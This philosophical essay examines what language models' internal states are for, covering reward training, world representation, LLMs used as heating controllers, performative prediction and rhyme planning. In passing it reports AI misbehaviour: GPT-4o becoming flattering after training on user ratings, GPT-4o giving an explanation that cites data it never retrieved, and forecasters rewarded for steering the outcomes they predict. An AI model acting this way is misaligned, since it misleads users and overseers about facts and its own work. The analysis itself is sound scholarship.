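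A model that always outputs "warm" predicts the texts very badly, but it predicts the hall perfectly because the hall becomes warm each time. A model that always outputs "cold" would also predict the hall perfectly, but the people in it would be cold. So if the developers rewarded correct forecasts of the hall rather than warmth, every value of p would earn the same reward.

A small fault can upset this balance. If the door sticks one time in ten, "warm" comes true nine times out of ten and "cold" comes true every time. If the model outputs "cold" with probability p, its average reward is then 0.9 + 0.1p, which is highest when it always outputs "cold". The developers wanted an accurate forecaster, but they have trained a model to leave the door open. Rewarding accuracy can therefore select an output for its effects if the output influences the outcome it predicts.

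Developers often limit how far reward training can change a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, people first compare responses, and developers use their preferences to train a reward model that scores new ones. They then train the language model to earn high scores while staying fairly close to its earlier behaviour. A common method subtracts a penalty from the score, equal to β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. In the hall with the reliable door, the best ratio of "cold" to "warm" under this penalty is 0.7 to 0.3 × e^(1/β). With β = 0.5, the probability of "cold", p, is about 0.24. This differs from both how often "cold" follows the phrase and the best setting for the hall, and it would be hard to guess from p alone what the model had been trained for.

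Garrin McGoldrick uses chess to draw a similar contrast, in an article that Stephen Downes summarises on his education blog. One system predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. A second system chooses the move most likely to win, and learned partly from games it generated itself. Both output a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second system a next-move predictor.

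*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a reason to think that a model can learn to write several coherent pages without training that rewards words for what they lead to. If some test can tell a stretch of the model's writing from real text, the model's next-token loss can be lowered. Lowering the loss far enough therefore makes long passages hard to tell from real ones. So if the opening of a model's story prepares for its ending, that isn't evidence that training selected the opening for that effect.

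### Text, the world or what people believe

The loss measures how well the model predicts tokens, but philosophers disagree about whether the functions of the model's internal states also concern tokens. Suppose a state becomes active when a text describes a cold room, and helps the model predict words like "draught" and "shiver". Its function might be to track a pattern in the text or to track cold rooms. The two usually go together in the training texts, so this is the same problem as the frog's.

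Thomas Hofweber and his co-authors favour the answer that stays closest to the formula, that the function is to model text. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that predicting the next token is a model's proximate function, but think its states can also have ultimate functions that concern the world. They set two conditions for a state to represent something in the world:

- the state carries information about that thing, and
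- selection has given it the function of carrying this information.

They think the first condition is easy to meet. A model learns about the world from texts by people who have dealt with it, much as most people learn about enriched uranium without encountering it.

The argument for the second condition is that people can describe one state of the world in a vast number of ways. A network could memorise the sentences, or represent the situation behind them and work out the likely words from it. Representing the situation takes far fewer weights, so pre-training should favour it.

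Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found directions in its activations that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the model was using this record of the board to predict moves.

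The experiment supports the claim that the state exists because it helps prediction, but it is less clear that the state's function is to track the board. In Othello the moves so far determine the position, so whatever tracks the board also tracks a complicated property of the list of moves. Neander would presumably say the state represents that property of the list, since the model is sensitive only to the moves. Someone who follows Millikan would ask what had to be true for the later layers to use the state successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries about exactly what a state represents are misguided once theories of content are treated as scientific theories. In a summary for the Brains Blog, they call the argument from pre-training tentative and find it most plausible in domains with strict formal constraints.

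In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein make the bolder claim that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world under leading theories of mental representation, including those based on information and on structural resemblance. Their evidence includes probing, in which a researcher trains a simple program to read facts about the world off a model's activations.

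A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it or that training selected the state for carrying it. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) makes a related point about a finding by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues. They found that the similarities among several models' activations for colour words partly match the similarities among the colours. The match was modest but unlikely to be chance. Williams points out that it could still be a by-product, because the models may mirror how people use words like "turquoise" and "violet", and that usage may mirror the colours. To show that a model represents colours, one has to show that its success at some task depends on the match with the colours themselves. This is difficult when all the model's tasks seem to begin and end in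 text. Williams concludes that representation of the world is a live empirical possibility, which seems right for most of the states that probes have found.

Post-training provides a stronger argument, and Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on it most. In their example, judges read pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one. An algorithm then makes the preferred answers more probable and the others less so. Internal states that carry information about the world persist because they help to produce the preferred answers. A state can have this function even if the model still makes mistakes, because the function depends on the standard used to select answers, which the model need not always meet.

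In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning (post-training, in the terms used here) is too marginal to determine whether a model's words are about anything, because it isn't what makes today's models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that he confuses how well a system performs with what its states are for. A frog's detector has a function even though it isn't impressive. Fine-tuning has also become more central to what models can do since Coelho Mollo and Millière first posted their paper in 2023.

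A more serious difficulty is that the judges can be wrong. If most of them believe that lightning never strikes the same place twice, they will prefer answers that repeat this, and training will favour whatever helps the model repeat it. Consistent with this, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) concludes that the states of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words tend to appear together. It also concludes that fine-tuning then redirects these states towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and ratings.

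Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that judges are right often enough, just as a beaver's tail splash means danger despite many false alarms. But false alarms didn't help the splashing persist, whereas judges' mistakes reinforce a model's states just as their correct choices do. When the judges' beliefs differ from the facts, training on their ratings favors what they believe. The case that training selects for tracking the world is stronger when a program does the scoring. If a model is rewarded when its code passes tests, whether the code passes doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

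Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that what matters is whether a representation connects directly with things in the world, but holds that the problem remains unsolved for language models. Ratings can still connect a model to the world, even if the model borrows that connection from the raters. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes one way a model might gain such a connection, in which the world shapes what people do, this shapes their language, and training turns the relations in that language into numerical relations inside the model. He concludes that a model may have a derivative kind of reference, weaker than a person's.

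Selection through somebody else's judgement is also common in nature. Predators ate the octopuses they spotted, so selection favoured skin that looked like the seabed to a predator. The skin's function can be described as matching the seabed or as looking like the seabed to predators, and the difference usually doesn't matter. It would matter if predators had a systematic blind spot, as human judges do. So a state selected by human ratings seems to have at least the function of helping to produce answers that people take to be true. Whether it also has the function of tracking the truth depends on how closely the ratings matched the facts on that subject.

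In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant asks about whole models rather than their internal states. He argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers construct, and not natural language or the world directly. This fits a chatbot's selection history quite well, since its makers choose both the pre-training texts and the standard for good answers.

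### Tracking is not yet regulating

Even if a model's states have the function of tracking the world, its predictions may not be control-oriented. Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves that its predictions could not alter, so training did not select its record of the board for steering a game. That record is a descriptive state in Shea's sense, if it represents the board at all. A state that training has favoured for making answers true is also descriptive, because training rewards the model for fitting its answers to the facts and not for changing the facts.

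In the hall with the door, training does favour an output because it changes the facts, but a model that always outputs "warm" still isn't regulating the hall. It would go on shutting the door in a heatwave. A regulator has to cope with disturbances, so the training would have to include some. Suppose the prompt contains the latest temperatures inside and outside, the model outputs "open" or "shut", and the reward falls as the hall's temperature moves away from 20 °C. Over many mild and freezing evenings, training would favour outputs that compensate for the weather. If an internal state that anticipates the next temperature helps the model choose, training would favour that state because it both predicts and helps to regulate the temperature, just as natural selection did with the animal's glucose predictor.

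A large model might already have such a state from pre-training, because anticipating temperatures helps predict weather reports. Reward training could then use the state without changing it much. Whether this gives the state a new function depends on why it persists. If the updates would have gradually removed it if it hadn't helped keep the hall at 20 °C, then they have maintained it for regulation, as recent selection maintains a penguin's flippers for swimming. But the penalty for moving away from the earlier model also preserves what pre-training built, whether or not it is useful. A state that survives only because of the penalty has not gained a regulatory function. To find out which explanation is right, developers could repeat the reward training without the penalty, or with the state disabled, and compare the results.

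Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss several robots that raise the same issue. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps, and separate software moves the robot. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded. On their view, connecting the model to a robot gives its states no new functions, however useful those states are to the robot. They contrast SayCan with vision-language-action models such as RT-2, whose developers train one network to turn images and instructions into movements. They write that some states in recent systems of this kind persist because they help to choose actions that "make the world come out a certain way".

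That is close to a description of control, but it needs qualifying for models that learn from recordings. Suppose a person guides a robot's arm to a cup and a network learns to reproduce the recorded movements. The recording is fixed, like a pre-training text, so a slightly wrong movement raises the loss but doesn't knock over the cup. Training favours movements that match the demonstrator's, and grasping the cup matters only because somebody kept the recordings in which this worked. The movements were selected for their effects before the network's training began, through the demonstrator's practice and the choice of recordings. If a network instead practises with a real or simulated cup and earns a reward for grasping it, its own training selects movements for their effects.

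### "Just a next-token predictor"

People often say that a language model is just a next-token predictor. Grzankowski and colleagues think this claim matters a lot, because it is hard to see why anyone should worry about the biases or dangers of a system that only predicts words. They compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, but that doesn't explain why the baseball model can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't help with whisking an egg.

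Grzankowski and colleagues draw a parallel with the gene's-eye view of evolution, on which selection acts only on genes. The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, such as genes, which pass on copies of themselves, from interactors, such as whole organisms, which live or die and so determine which genes spread. Biologists need both to explain evolution. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that, similarly, token prediction assembles a sentence, but an explanation must also mention the network of associations that makes the sentence a sensible answer. On this view, a model is both a next-token predictor and a device for mapping relations among tokens.

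The argument shows that "next-token predictor" explains too little, but not that the model has any other function. Two maps can both be for finding one's way, even though that function doesn't explain why one of them shows Paris. Similarly, a model may have learned the associations only because they improve its predictions, in which case mapping them is a means to prediction.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, answers the dismissal of AI as just a next-token predictor by comparing AI with people. On the levels at which an AI predicts the next token, a person predicts the next sense datum, and nobody concludes that people do nothing else. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks a system built on prediction can't do anything more. But if predictive processing is right, evolution favoured the brain's predictions because of what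 animals did with them, whereas pre-training favours a model's predictions whether or not anybody uses them. "Just a predictor" therefore describes a model with no post-training better than it describes a brain.

In their other argument, Grzankowski and colleagues compare post-training to the way products acquire new functions. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as one. WD-40 began as a spray for driving water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company doesn't seem to have changed the basic product to make it lubricate better, so Grzankowski and colleagues still count it as a water displacer. A product's function changes when people use it in a new way and it is then developed further for that use, but not through use alone. Chatbots are like Play-Doh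 because developers have trained them further to answer questions and give advice.

Unlike Play-Doh, which nobody now makes for cleaning wallpaper, a chatbot still works by predicting tokens. Training on demonstrations even uses the same loss as pre-training. Post-training adds the function of answering questions, which prediction serves. With the comparison adjusted in this way, the argument is a good one on any account that bases function on selection.

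If a company connects a purely pre-trained model to a boiler, the model might keep a hall comfortable for ten years. Judged by its selection history, it would still be for predicting text, unless someone adjusted it or chose it over another model because of how well it heated the hall.

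## What deployment adds to a language model's function

The people in that hall would probably say the model is for heating it, whatever the training records show, because that is what they use it for. Whether use can give a thing a function is more a question about artefacts than organs, and some philosophers of technology have answered it without requiring selection among rivals.

### One prediction in three uses

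Suppose a language model receives the line "Hall 17 °C, outside 4 °C, heater setting (0 to 9):" and gives the token "6" a probability of 0.5 and "7" a probability of 0.25.

An archive might use the model to compress old heating logs. A compression program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. Here "6" takes one bit, "7" takes two, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand would take about ten. A trainee caretaker might instead type the line into a chatbot, which shows her "6". A program could also send "6" to the hall's heater and put the new temperature in the next prompt.

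The network performs the same computation each time, but which predictions are good depends on how they are used. If the logs come from a caretaker who was stingy with the heating and usually chose 3 on such evenings, the archive needs a model that gives "3" a high probability. The same model would leave the hall cold if it set the heater. Which predictions are good for the trainee depends on whether she wants to know what caretakers did or what they should do. The archive also benefits from accurate probabilities for every token. A heater program that always takes the most likely token depends only on which token that is, so it would work just as well if "6" had a probability of 0.9.

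On Cummins's account, the model has a different function in each use, because each use places it in a different containing system. This does not determine whether any of these uses gives the model a standard it is supposed to meet.

### Language models that set the heating

In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) report a winter trial in a 322 m² office in Yokohama, where about 19 people worked on an average day. Every two hours, software gave the language model GPT-4 a prompt with indoor and outdoor temperatures, the settings of the seven air-conditioning units, an estimate of their power use, and the workers' comfort ratings, from −3 for cold to +3 for hot. The prompt also listed earlier settings, each with the temperature, ratings and estimated power use two hours later. GPT-4 then proposed a temperature for each unit. The software ran GPT-4 ten times and used the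 most common answer, and people checked the settings for safety.

On comparison days the units stayed at 23 °C. When GPT-4 proposed the settings, measured electricity use was 47.92% lower, and the comfort measure, which counts cold and hot ratings alike, was 26.36% better. Savings remained large after adjusting for outdoor temperature and the number of people. The review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) lists this trial as run in a real office, while many of the other systems it lists ran only in simulation.

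The trial shows that the whole arrangement did better than a fixed setting of 23 °C, but not that GPT-4's predictions were responsible. In the examples Sawada and colleagues describe, GPT-4 chose 19 or 20 °C, or switched a unit off once people were comfortable. A simple rule that did the same might have saved as much, but the trial didn't test one.

A simulation isolates the model's contribution better. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems*, Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the same task and prompt. Every minute for about six hours, each model received the temperature in a simulated box, the temperature outside it and a changing target. It returned a heater power from 0 to 1 and a command to turn the fan on or off. Qwen-3 14B, with 14 billion weights, had an average error of 0.086 °C. The two smallest models, Gemma-3 1B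 and Phi-4 Mini, left the box several degrees too cold for most of the run. One of Gemma-3's explanations described turning on the fan as a way to raise the temperature, although the fan cools the box.

Since only the model changed, Qwen-3's weights must have contributed to the better regulation. It is less clear that they did so by predicting the temperature. The prompt explained what the heater and fan do and asked for smaller control values near the target, and a device that just multiplies the current error by a constant could follow that advice without predicting anything. In another test, Østensen and colleagues let Qwen-3 and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, try out plans in a physics simulator that forecast ten minutes ahead, and control became smoother. In that test, the simulator's forecasts were clearly for control, while the language model's role was to propose plans and choose among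 them.

The prompt also determined what counted as success. One version made minimal use of the heater the first priority and accuracy the second. Qwen-3's error rose only to 0.098 °C, but the error of a mid-sized model, Mistral 7B, rose from below 1 °C to 6.536 °C because Mistral almost stopped heating. Østensen and colleagues count this as a failure to balance the two aims. Read literally, though, the prompt ranked the aims, and Mistral did very well on the first.

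Real hardware gives similar but less precise results. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) connected GPT-4o to the heater and fan of a small greenhouse with a live plant. The model could follow a changing target from the prompt alone. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) compares such a controller with model predictive control, which plans ahead with an explicit model. Model predictive control had the lowest error, but the thermometer was only accurate to within 0.5 °C, so we can't tell from this comparison which was better.

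### Use plans

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, explain an artefact's function by its place in a use plan, a series of actions that someone takes to reach a goal. Making coffee, for example, involves filling the pot with water and the filter with grounds. They call their theory the ICE theory, because it combines elements of intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories. According to it, a person justifiably ascribes a capacity to an item as its function, relative to a use plan and a body of evidence, if and only if

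- she believes that the item has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of it,
- she can justify these beliefs from the evidence, and
- she passed the plan on to others and testified to these beliefs, or she received the plan along with testimony that its designer held them.

The same aspirin can be a painkiller when someone takes a high dose for a headache and a blood thinner when someone takes a low daily dose to prevent clots. Similarly, one set of language model weights can be a compressor in an archive, an adviser for a trainee and a heating controller in a hall. The controller has its function from its first day of use if somebody has good reason to expect it to work.

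Deployment can add a function to a language model without changing its weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an unmodified shell used to scrape hides is as important for understanding a culture as a flint scraper made for the purpose. Grzankowski and colleagues held that WD-40 is still a water displacer, because its makers never developed it further as a lubricant. Houkes and Vermaas could reply that people have long passed on a plan for spraying it on squeaky hinges, and that WD-40 is a lubricant relative to this plan.

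They also distinguish proper use, which follows a socially established plan, from alternative use. Opening a tin of paint with a screwdriver is an alternative use, and it doesn't make the screwdriver a tin opener. Similarly, as long as only a few engineers are experimenting with chatbots as thermostats, controlling the heating is an alternative use of a chatbot. It could become a proper use if recognised designers published a plan for it and building managers adopted that plan.

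In the case of the electrician's mistake, nobody has a plan for the forecasting unit to warm the room, so on this theory warming the room is not the unit's function. It would become the unit's function if the tenants discovered the mistake, left the wires as they were and told the next tenants why. Dong and Piccinini's account gives a different result because it requires only a regular contribution to the tenants' goals.

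The theory is about when people are justified in ascribing a function, which can depend on what they know. A building manager who has read Østensen and colleagues' results could justifiably ascribe the function of controlling a heater to Qwen-3, but not to Gemma-3. A manager who has only read a persuasive brochure for Gemma-3 might be justified in ascribing that function to it, if relying on brochures is reasonable.

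### Intentions and reproduction

Millikan's theory connects function with intention more directly. An intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends, and anything she makes as a means to that end derives its function from the intention. The octopus's new skin pattern gets its function in the same way. So if an engineer builds a controller to keep a hall at 20 °C, that is the controller's function, even if it's the only one of its kind and never works.

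She made the prompt, the software and the connections. Each setting the model outputs in reply to her prompt also exists because of her intention, so it can derive the function of warming the hall from that intention. It is less obvious that she gives this function to the weights, because a company had already trained them and may have intended a general assistant.

In a chapter of *Doing Things with Things*, the philosopher Beth Preston distinguishes an artefact's designer, maker and user. With language models, one firm can play several of these roles. The engineer's firm uses the AI company's model and designs a controller, so "the designer's intention" could refer to the AI company's intention or the engineer's.

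Preston argues that a designer's intentions are not enough to give an artefact a function. One reason to doubt that they are is that people can intend a thing to do something it could never do. If the engineer builds her controller around Gemma-3 and the hall stays cold all winter, it seems generous to say that the model is for heating and has malfunctioned. Millikan can say that the controller is for heating and has malfunctioned, because her theory of derived functions allows for designs that fail.

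Preston instead distinguishes system functions from proper functions. A system function is what a thing currently contributes to a larger system, as in Cummins's account. An artefact's proper function depends on its history. It is the effect of earlier artefacts of its type that led people to keep making them. The Gemma-3 controller has regulation as neither kind of function, since it doesn't regulate and nobody has copied it for regulating. A Qwen-3 controller that works would have regulation as a system function straight away. If the firm then sold a thousand copies because the first kept its hall comfortable, regulation would become the copies' proper function.

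In that case, the firm reproduces a kit consisting of the weights, a prompt, software and connections to sensors and a heater. Each kit contains these weights because they worked in the first one, so they have some claim to the proper function of regulating, as part of the kit. Millions of copies in chatbots have identical weights but no such history. This difference would also separate the hall display's copy from the boiler's, although the two shared all their training. The boiler's copy could be for regulation because it came in a kit that people reproduced for regulating, even though no update to its weights was related to heating.

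Deployment could give two copies of a model different functions even if their weights are the same. Two identical springs from one factory can likewise have different functions, one for closing a door and the other for measuring weight.

### The model, the assembly and the people

A language model inside a system that regulates a room may have a narrower job than the system itself. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), the goal is to keep the average temperature of two small heaters at a target while a constant disturbance cools one of them. One language-model agent proposes power levels for the heaters, and another agent checks whether the proposal would bring the average closer to the target. If it wouldn't, a third agent revises the proposal and the check runs again.

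A perfect checker could make up for a very poor proposer. Suppose the proposer picked power levels at random, and half of all choices moved the temperature in the right direction. The chance that at least one of four proposals would pass is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. The assembly would then regulate the heaters even though the proposer contained no information about what they do. To find out how much the proposer's predictions matter, we would have to replace it with such a random source and measure the temperature again.

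Regulation is divided differently in the Yokohama office. Thermostats in the air-conditioning units keep the air near a set temperature, and GPT-4's proposals change that setting every two hours in response to comfort ratings and power use. The units therefore regulate temperature, while the larger system, which includes the people who supply the ratings and check the settings, regulates comfort by changing the set temperature.

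A model that helps the assembly keep the room near a target has a regulatory function as part of that assembly, on any theory of function that counts present contributions. This is true even though people choose the target and can change it from comfort to saving electricity by adding a sentence to the prompt, without changing any weights. A tenant can likewise turn the dial on an ordinary heater, and the heater's forecast is still for regulation.

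On the ICE theory, the model would be most exactly described as having the function of proposing suitable settings, relative to a plan whose goal is a comfortable office. This description also makes it easier to say what has failed. In one run that Rasheed and colleagues report, the greenhouse was at 28.4 °C and the target was 31 °C. GPT-4o was supposed to look up earlier experiments in a database, but the query failed. The model still proposed 75% heating with the fan on, and its explanation cited historical data it had never retrieved. The database failed to supply the evidence, and the model then failed to propose a setting based on it, though the heater and fan could still have followed their commands perfectly.

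### A dispute about the missing loop

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) use active inference to compare generative AI with organisms. They argue that generative AI systems learn passive models, whereas an organism's model has to capture and control the sensory consequences of its own actions. An organism constantly tests its model by acting, and they think this testing is essential to genuine understanding.

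In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) replied to an earlier version of this comparison that the difference is one of degree. A language model's outputs affect the world when people publish them, carry out plans they contain, feed them to other software or pick up ideas from them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore count the outputs as actions. In their view, models mostly lacked a way to perceive the effects, so the loop from action to perception was either open or very slow. Developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and the new training data included little of what the previous generation had done in deployment.

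The heating experiments have a much faster loop. In Østensen and colleagues' simulation, the model's command changes the box's temperature, and the next prompt, a minute later, includes the result. In Yokohama, the prompt lists what happened after each earlier setting, so GPT-4 could adapt to the office within a few days. The models' weights stay the same throughout. Kulveit and colleagues count learning from the prompt as a minimal way of closing the loop, but distinguish it from feedback that reaches later training. Pezzulo's group is right that a model acquires its knowledge passively in pre-training, where its predictions don't alter the text, but a system containing the trained model need not be passive.

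Closing the loop isn't enough to make a language model perform active inference either. According to that theory, when a woman reaches for a grape, her arm moves until its angle matches her brain's prediction. In the heated box, the temperature moves towards a target that somebody wrote in the prompt, and the model may not predict any temperature at all.

An engineer could build a heater that worked more like the arm. Its software would have a language model continue a temperature log, then heat or cool the hall until the thermometer showed the predicted number. The prediction would be a set point and, in Shea's terms, directive. But a model that predicts text well would probably supply poor set points, because pre-training favours predictions that follow the text so far. If the log reads 17, 17, 17, the most likely continuation is 17, and the hall stays cold. The woman's brain, by contrast,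 keeps predicting an elbow angle of 90 degrees even though her elbow is at 30.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Kulveit and colleagues expected a tighter feedback loop to lead models to change the world to fit their predictions, simply because training reduces prediction error. Whether this happens depends on how training treats outcomes the model has influenced.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, suppose a hall's website publishes a probability q that the hall will be busy in the evening. Some people come only if they expect company, so the hall is actually busy with probability

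p = 0.2 + 0.6q

If the site first publishes q = 0.9, the hall is busy on 74% of evenings. The developers retrain the forecaster on these evenings, and it publishes 0.74. The hall is then busy on 64.4% of evenings, so the next version publishes 0.644. Each round cuts the forecast's distance from 0.5 by 40%, until it settles at q = 0.5, where the share of busy evenings is also 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. Retraining no longer changes the forecast because it is correct about the outcomes it helps to produce.

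Its average loss, with natural logarithms, is

R(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is 0.693 at q = 0.5, the same as for guessing a fair coin. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) contrasts stability with performative optimality, which means having the lowest loss once the forecast's effect on the outcome counts too. In this example the best forecasts are about 0.83 and 0.17, with a loss of about 0.665.

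The two procedures differ because the slope of R has two parts:

[−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q)] + 0.6 × log((1 − q)/q)

The part in square brackets is the slope with p held fixed. The other part comes from the forecast's influence on p. At q = 0.6, p is 0.56 and the bracket is about +0.17, so ordinary retraining lowers the forecast towards 0.5. But the other part is about −0.24, which makes the total slope negative, so raising the forecast would reduce the loss. Retraining therefore moves the site's forecast to 0.5, where the loss is higher than at any nearby forecast.

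A forecast of 0.83 makes the hall busy on about 70% of evenings. It is overconfident, but it does better than 0.5 because the evenings have become more alike and so easier to predict. A forecast of 0.17 does equally well by keeping people away. Correcting the overconfidence would undo some of the gain. If the site published 0.7, the hall would be busy on only 62% of evenings and the loss would rise to about 0.679.

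A closed loop leads to steering only if something selects forecasts for their total effect on the loss. A company could do this without meaning to, by publishing different forecasts in different towns and keeping the one with the lowest loss. The difference between a loss of 0.693 and one of 0.665 is small compared with the variation from evening to evening, so it would take about 2,700 independent evenings for the difference to exceed two standard errors. One hall would need more than seven years to collect that much data, but a company with a thousand similar halls could do it in three days.

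On Garson's account, the winning forecast might acquire the function of making evenings more alike, because that effect helped it outperform the other forecasts. It still wouldn't be regulating attendance for anyone's benefit, since it could pass the company's test as easily with an empty hall as with a full one. Its influence on the hall serves accurate prediction, whereas in Seth's instrumental inference prediction serves control.

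### When use enters the training history

Kulveit and colleagues described three ways deployment might feed back into training. A model's outputs could reach the next model's training text through the web, developers could fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or training could continue while people use the model. If the next model learns only to predict the resulting text, each update treats that text as given, as in the hall's retraining. The model may drift as its outputs change the data, but the updates don't favour an output for having changed the data.

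Training on users' reactions can make the effects of a model's earlier answers part of its selection history, which training on text alone doesn't do. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering, and later said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The ratings came from people who had used earlier versions, and training then favoured the kinds of answers they liked. The effect selected for was approval, though, which was not a variable that anyone wanted to keep within bounds.

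Heating controllers could acquire a more relevant history through reward training. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) concerns such training for a model that controls the air supply to several parts of a building. If the reward depends on keeping those parts comfortable as weather and occupancy change, training can favour internal states because they help regulate conditions there. On Shea's account, regulation could then be a task function of the model, and the model would keep that function even while the fans were disconnected.

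Suppose the Yokohama system's makers did the same with their own records, updating GPT-4's weights to reward settings that people had rated comfortable. Before the update, GPT-4's proposals would have regulated the office only by being used there. Afterward, some of the weights would have their values because earlier proposals had kept people comfortable, and a copy of those weights used in another building would have the same history.

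## Regulation inside a language model

In the Yokohama office, GPT-4 helped regulate people's comfort, something outside its network. A language model might also regulate something of its own, such as the confidence of its predictions or whether its answer stays on topic. If some of its internal predictions helped with this, a causal-role theorist could call them control-oriented even if nobody had connected the model to a heater.

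### What would count as regulation

A language model's network is a stack of layers. For each token, the activations pass from the first layer to the last, and later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones. Nothing passes back, so the last layer can't change what the first has already computed for the same token. The network can still correct an error if a later layer offsets what an earlier one did, or if the model outputs a token, takes it in as input, and continues differently because of it.

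The tests that an investigator would run on a heated room, by disturbing the temperature and then the model, suggest four criteria for a network:

- some variable stays near a value or within a range although something disturbs it,
- the network contains a signal that changes when the variable deviates,
- a change that depends on this signal reduces the deviation, and
- the compensation fails, or goes wrong in a predictable way, when a researcher alters the supposed model.

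The variable a model regulates can be an internal quantity such as confidence, a property of the text the model writes, or something outside the network such as a hall's temperature. Evidence that a model regulates one of these is not evidence that it regulates the others. Influencing a variable is also not enough to regulate it. Someone who throws a ball at a target influences where it lands but can't correct its path after letting go, so a gust of wind can make it miss.

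Regulation without prediction is easy to find in a network because engineers build it in. Many language models normalise their activations by dividing each number by the root mean square of all of them. The activations (3, 4) have a root mean square of about 3.54 and become (0.85, 1.13). If something doubles them to (6, 8), the divisor doubles too and the result is the same. If a researcher fixes the divisor at 3.54, the result doubles. So the network holds the size of its normalised activations constant, but the divisor doesn't predict anything. To show that a prediction serves control inside a network, researchers have to show that the network's compensation for a disturbance depends on that prediction.

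### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025 interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers split the model's activations into features, patterns that tend to accompany one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. At the line break, before the model had output any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The "rabbit" features also promoted words that could lead up to "rabbit", such as "like" in a comparison.

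When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model began the line in a way that suited "habit" instead. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. In the couplet they studied most closely, these changes affected the last word only when they made them at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

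When the model writes, the "rabbit" feature predicts the last word of the line and helps to produce it, so its current role seems directive. In pre-training, the same feature could only help the model anticipate a line that somebody else had already written, so its selection history there supports a descriptive reading. The feature itself need not have changed between pre-training and writing.

Replacing "rabbit" with "green" shows that the feature affects how the line ends, but not that the model would correct a line that went off course. Researchers could test this by forcing the model to output a few words that don't lead toward "rabbit", then letting it finish the line. If it usually got back to "rabbit", and did so less often after they suppressed the feature, the plan would be regulating the text. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the model is more like the person throwing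 a ball, who aims but can't correct the ball's path after letting go.

A year earlier, Wu, Morris and Levine had asked whether models prepare for later tokens. An activation could help with later tokens because training shaped it for that, or only because what helps predict the next token also happens to be useful later. To separate these explanations, they trained some models without letting later tokens influence how training adjusted earlier activations. On an artificial task, ordinary training produced preparation. On natural text, small models did nearly as well without preparation, though it seemed to matter more in larger ones.

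Later work on rhymes covers more models but disagrees about how common planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a model represents a goal word in advance, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words leading up to the goal word. Adding a vector (a list of numbers, one for each activation) at the end of the first line could change both the rhyme and the words before it, and the paper calls implicit planning a universal mechanism. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied three families of models at more than ten sizes. They could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But when they swapped activations between runs, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on this information.

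Both results could be right. Adding a vector shows how the later layers would respond to such a signal, whereas a swap is a better test of what they normally use. Similarly, the electrician's display unit could always have controlled a heater, but it did so only after he connected it to one.

### Coming back to the subject

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Llama-3.3-70B to explain things like how to calculate a probability. While it answered, they strengthened a feature for an unrelated subject at every token. In one case the feature concerned body positions, and the model began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Another language model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second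 attempt still mentioned an irrelevant law of optics.

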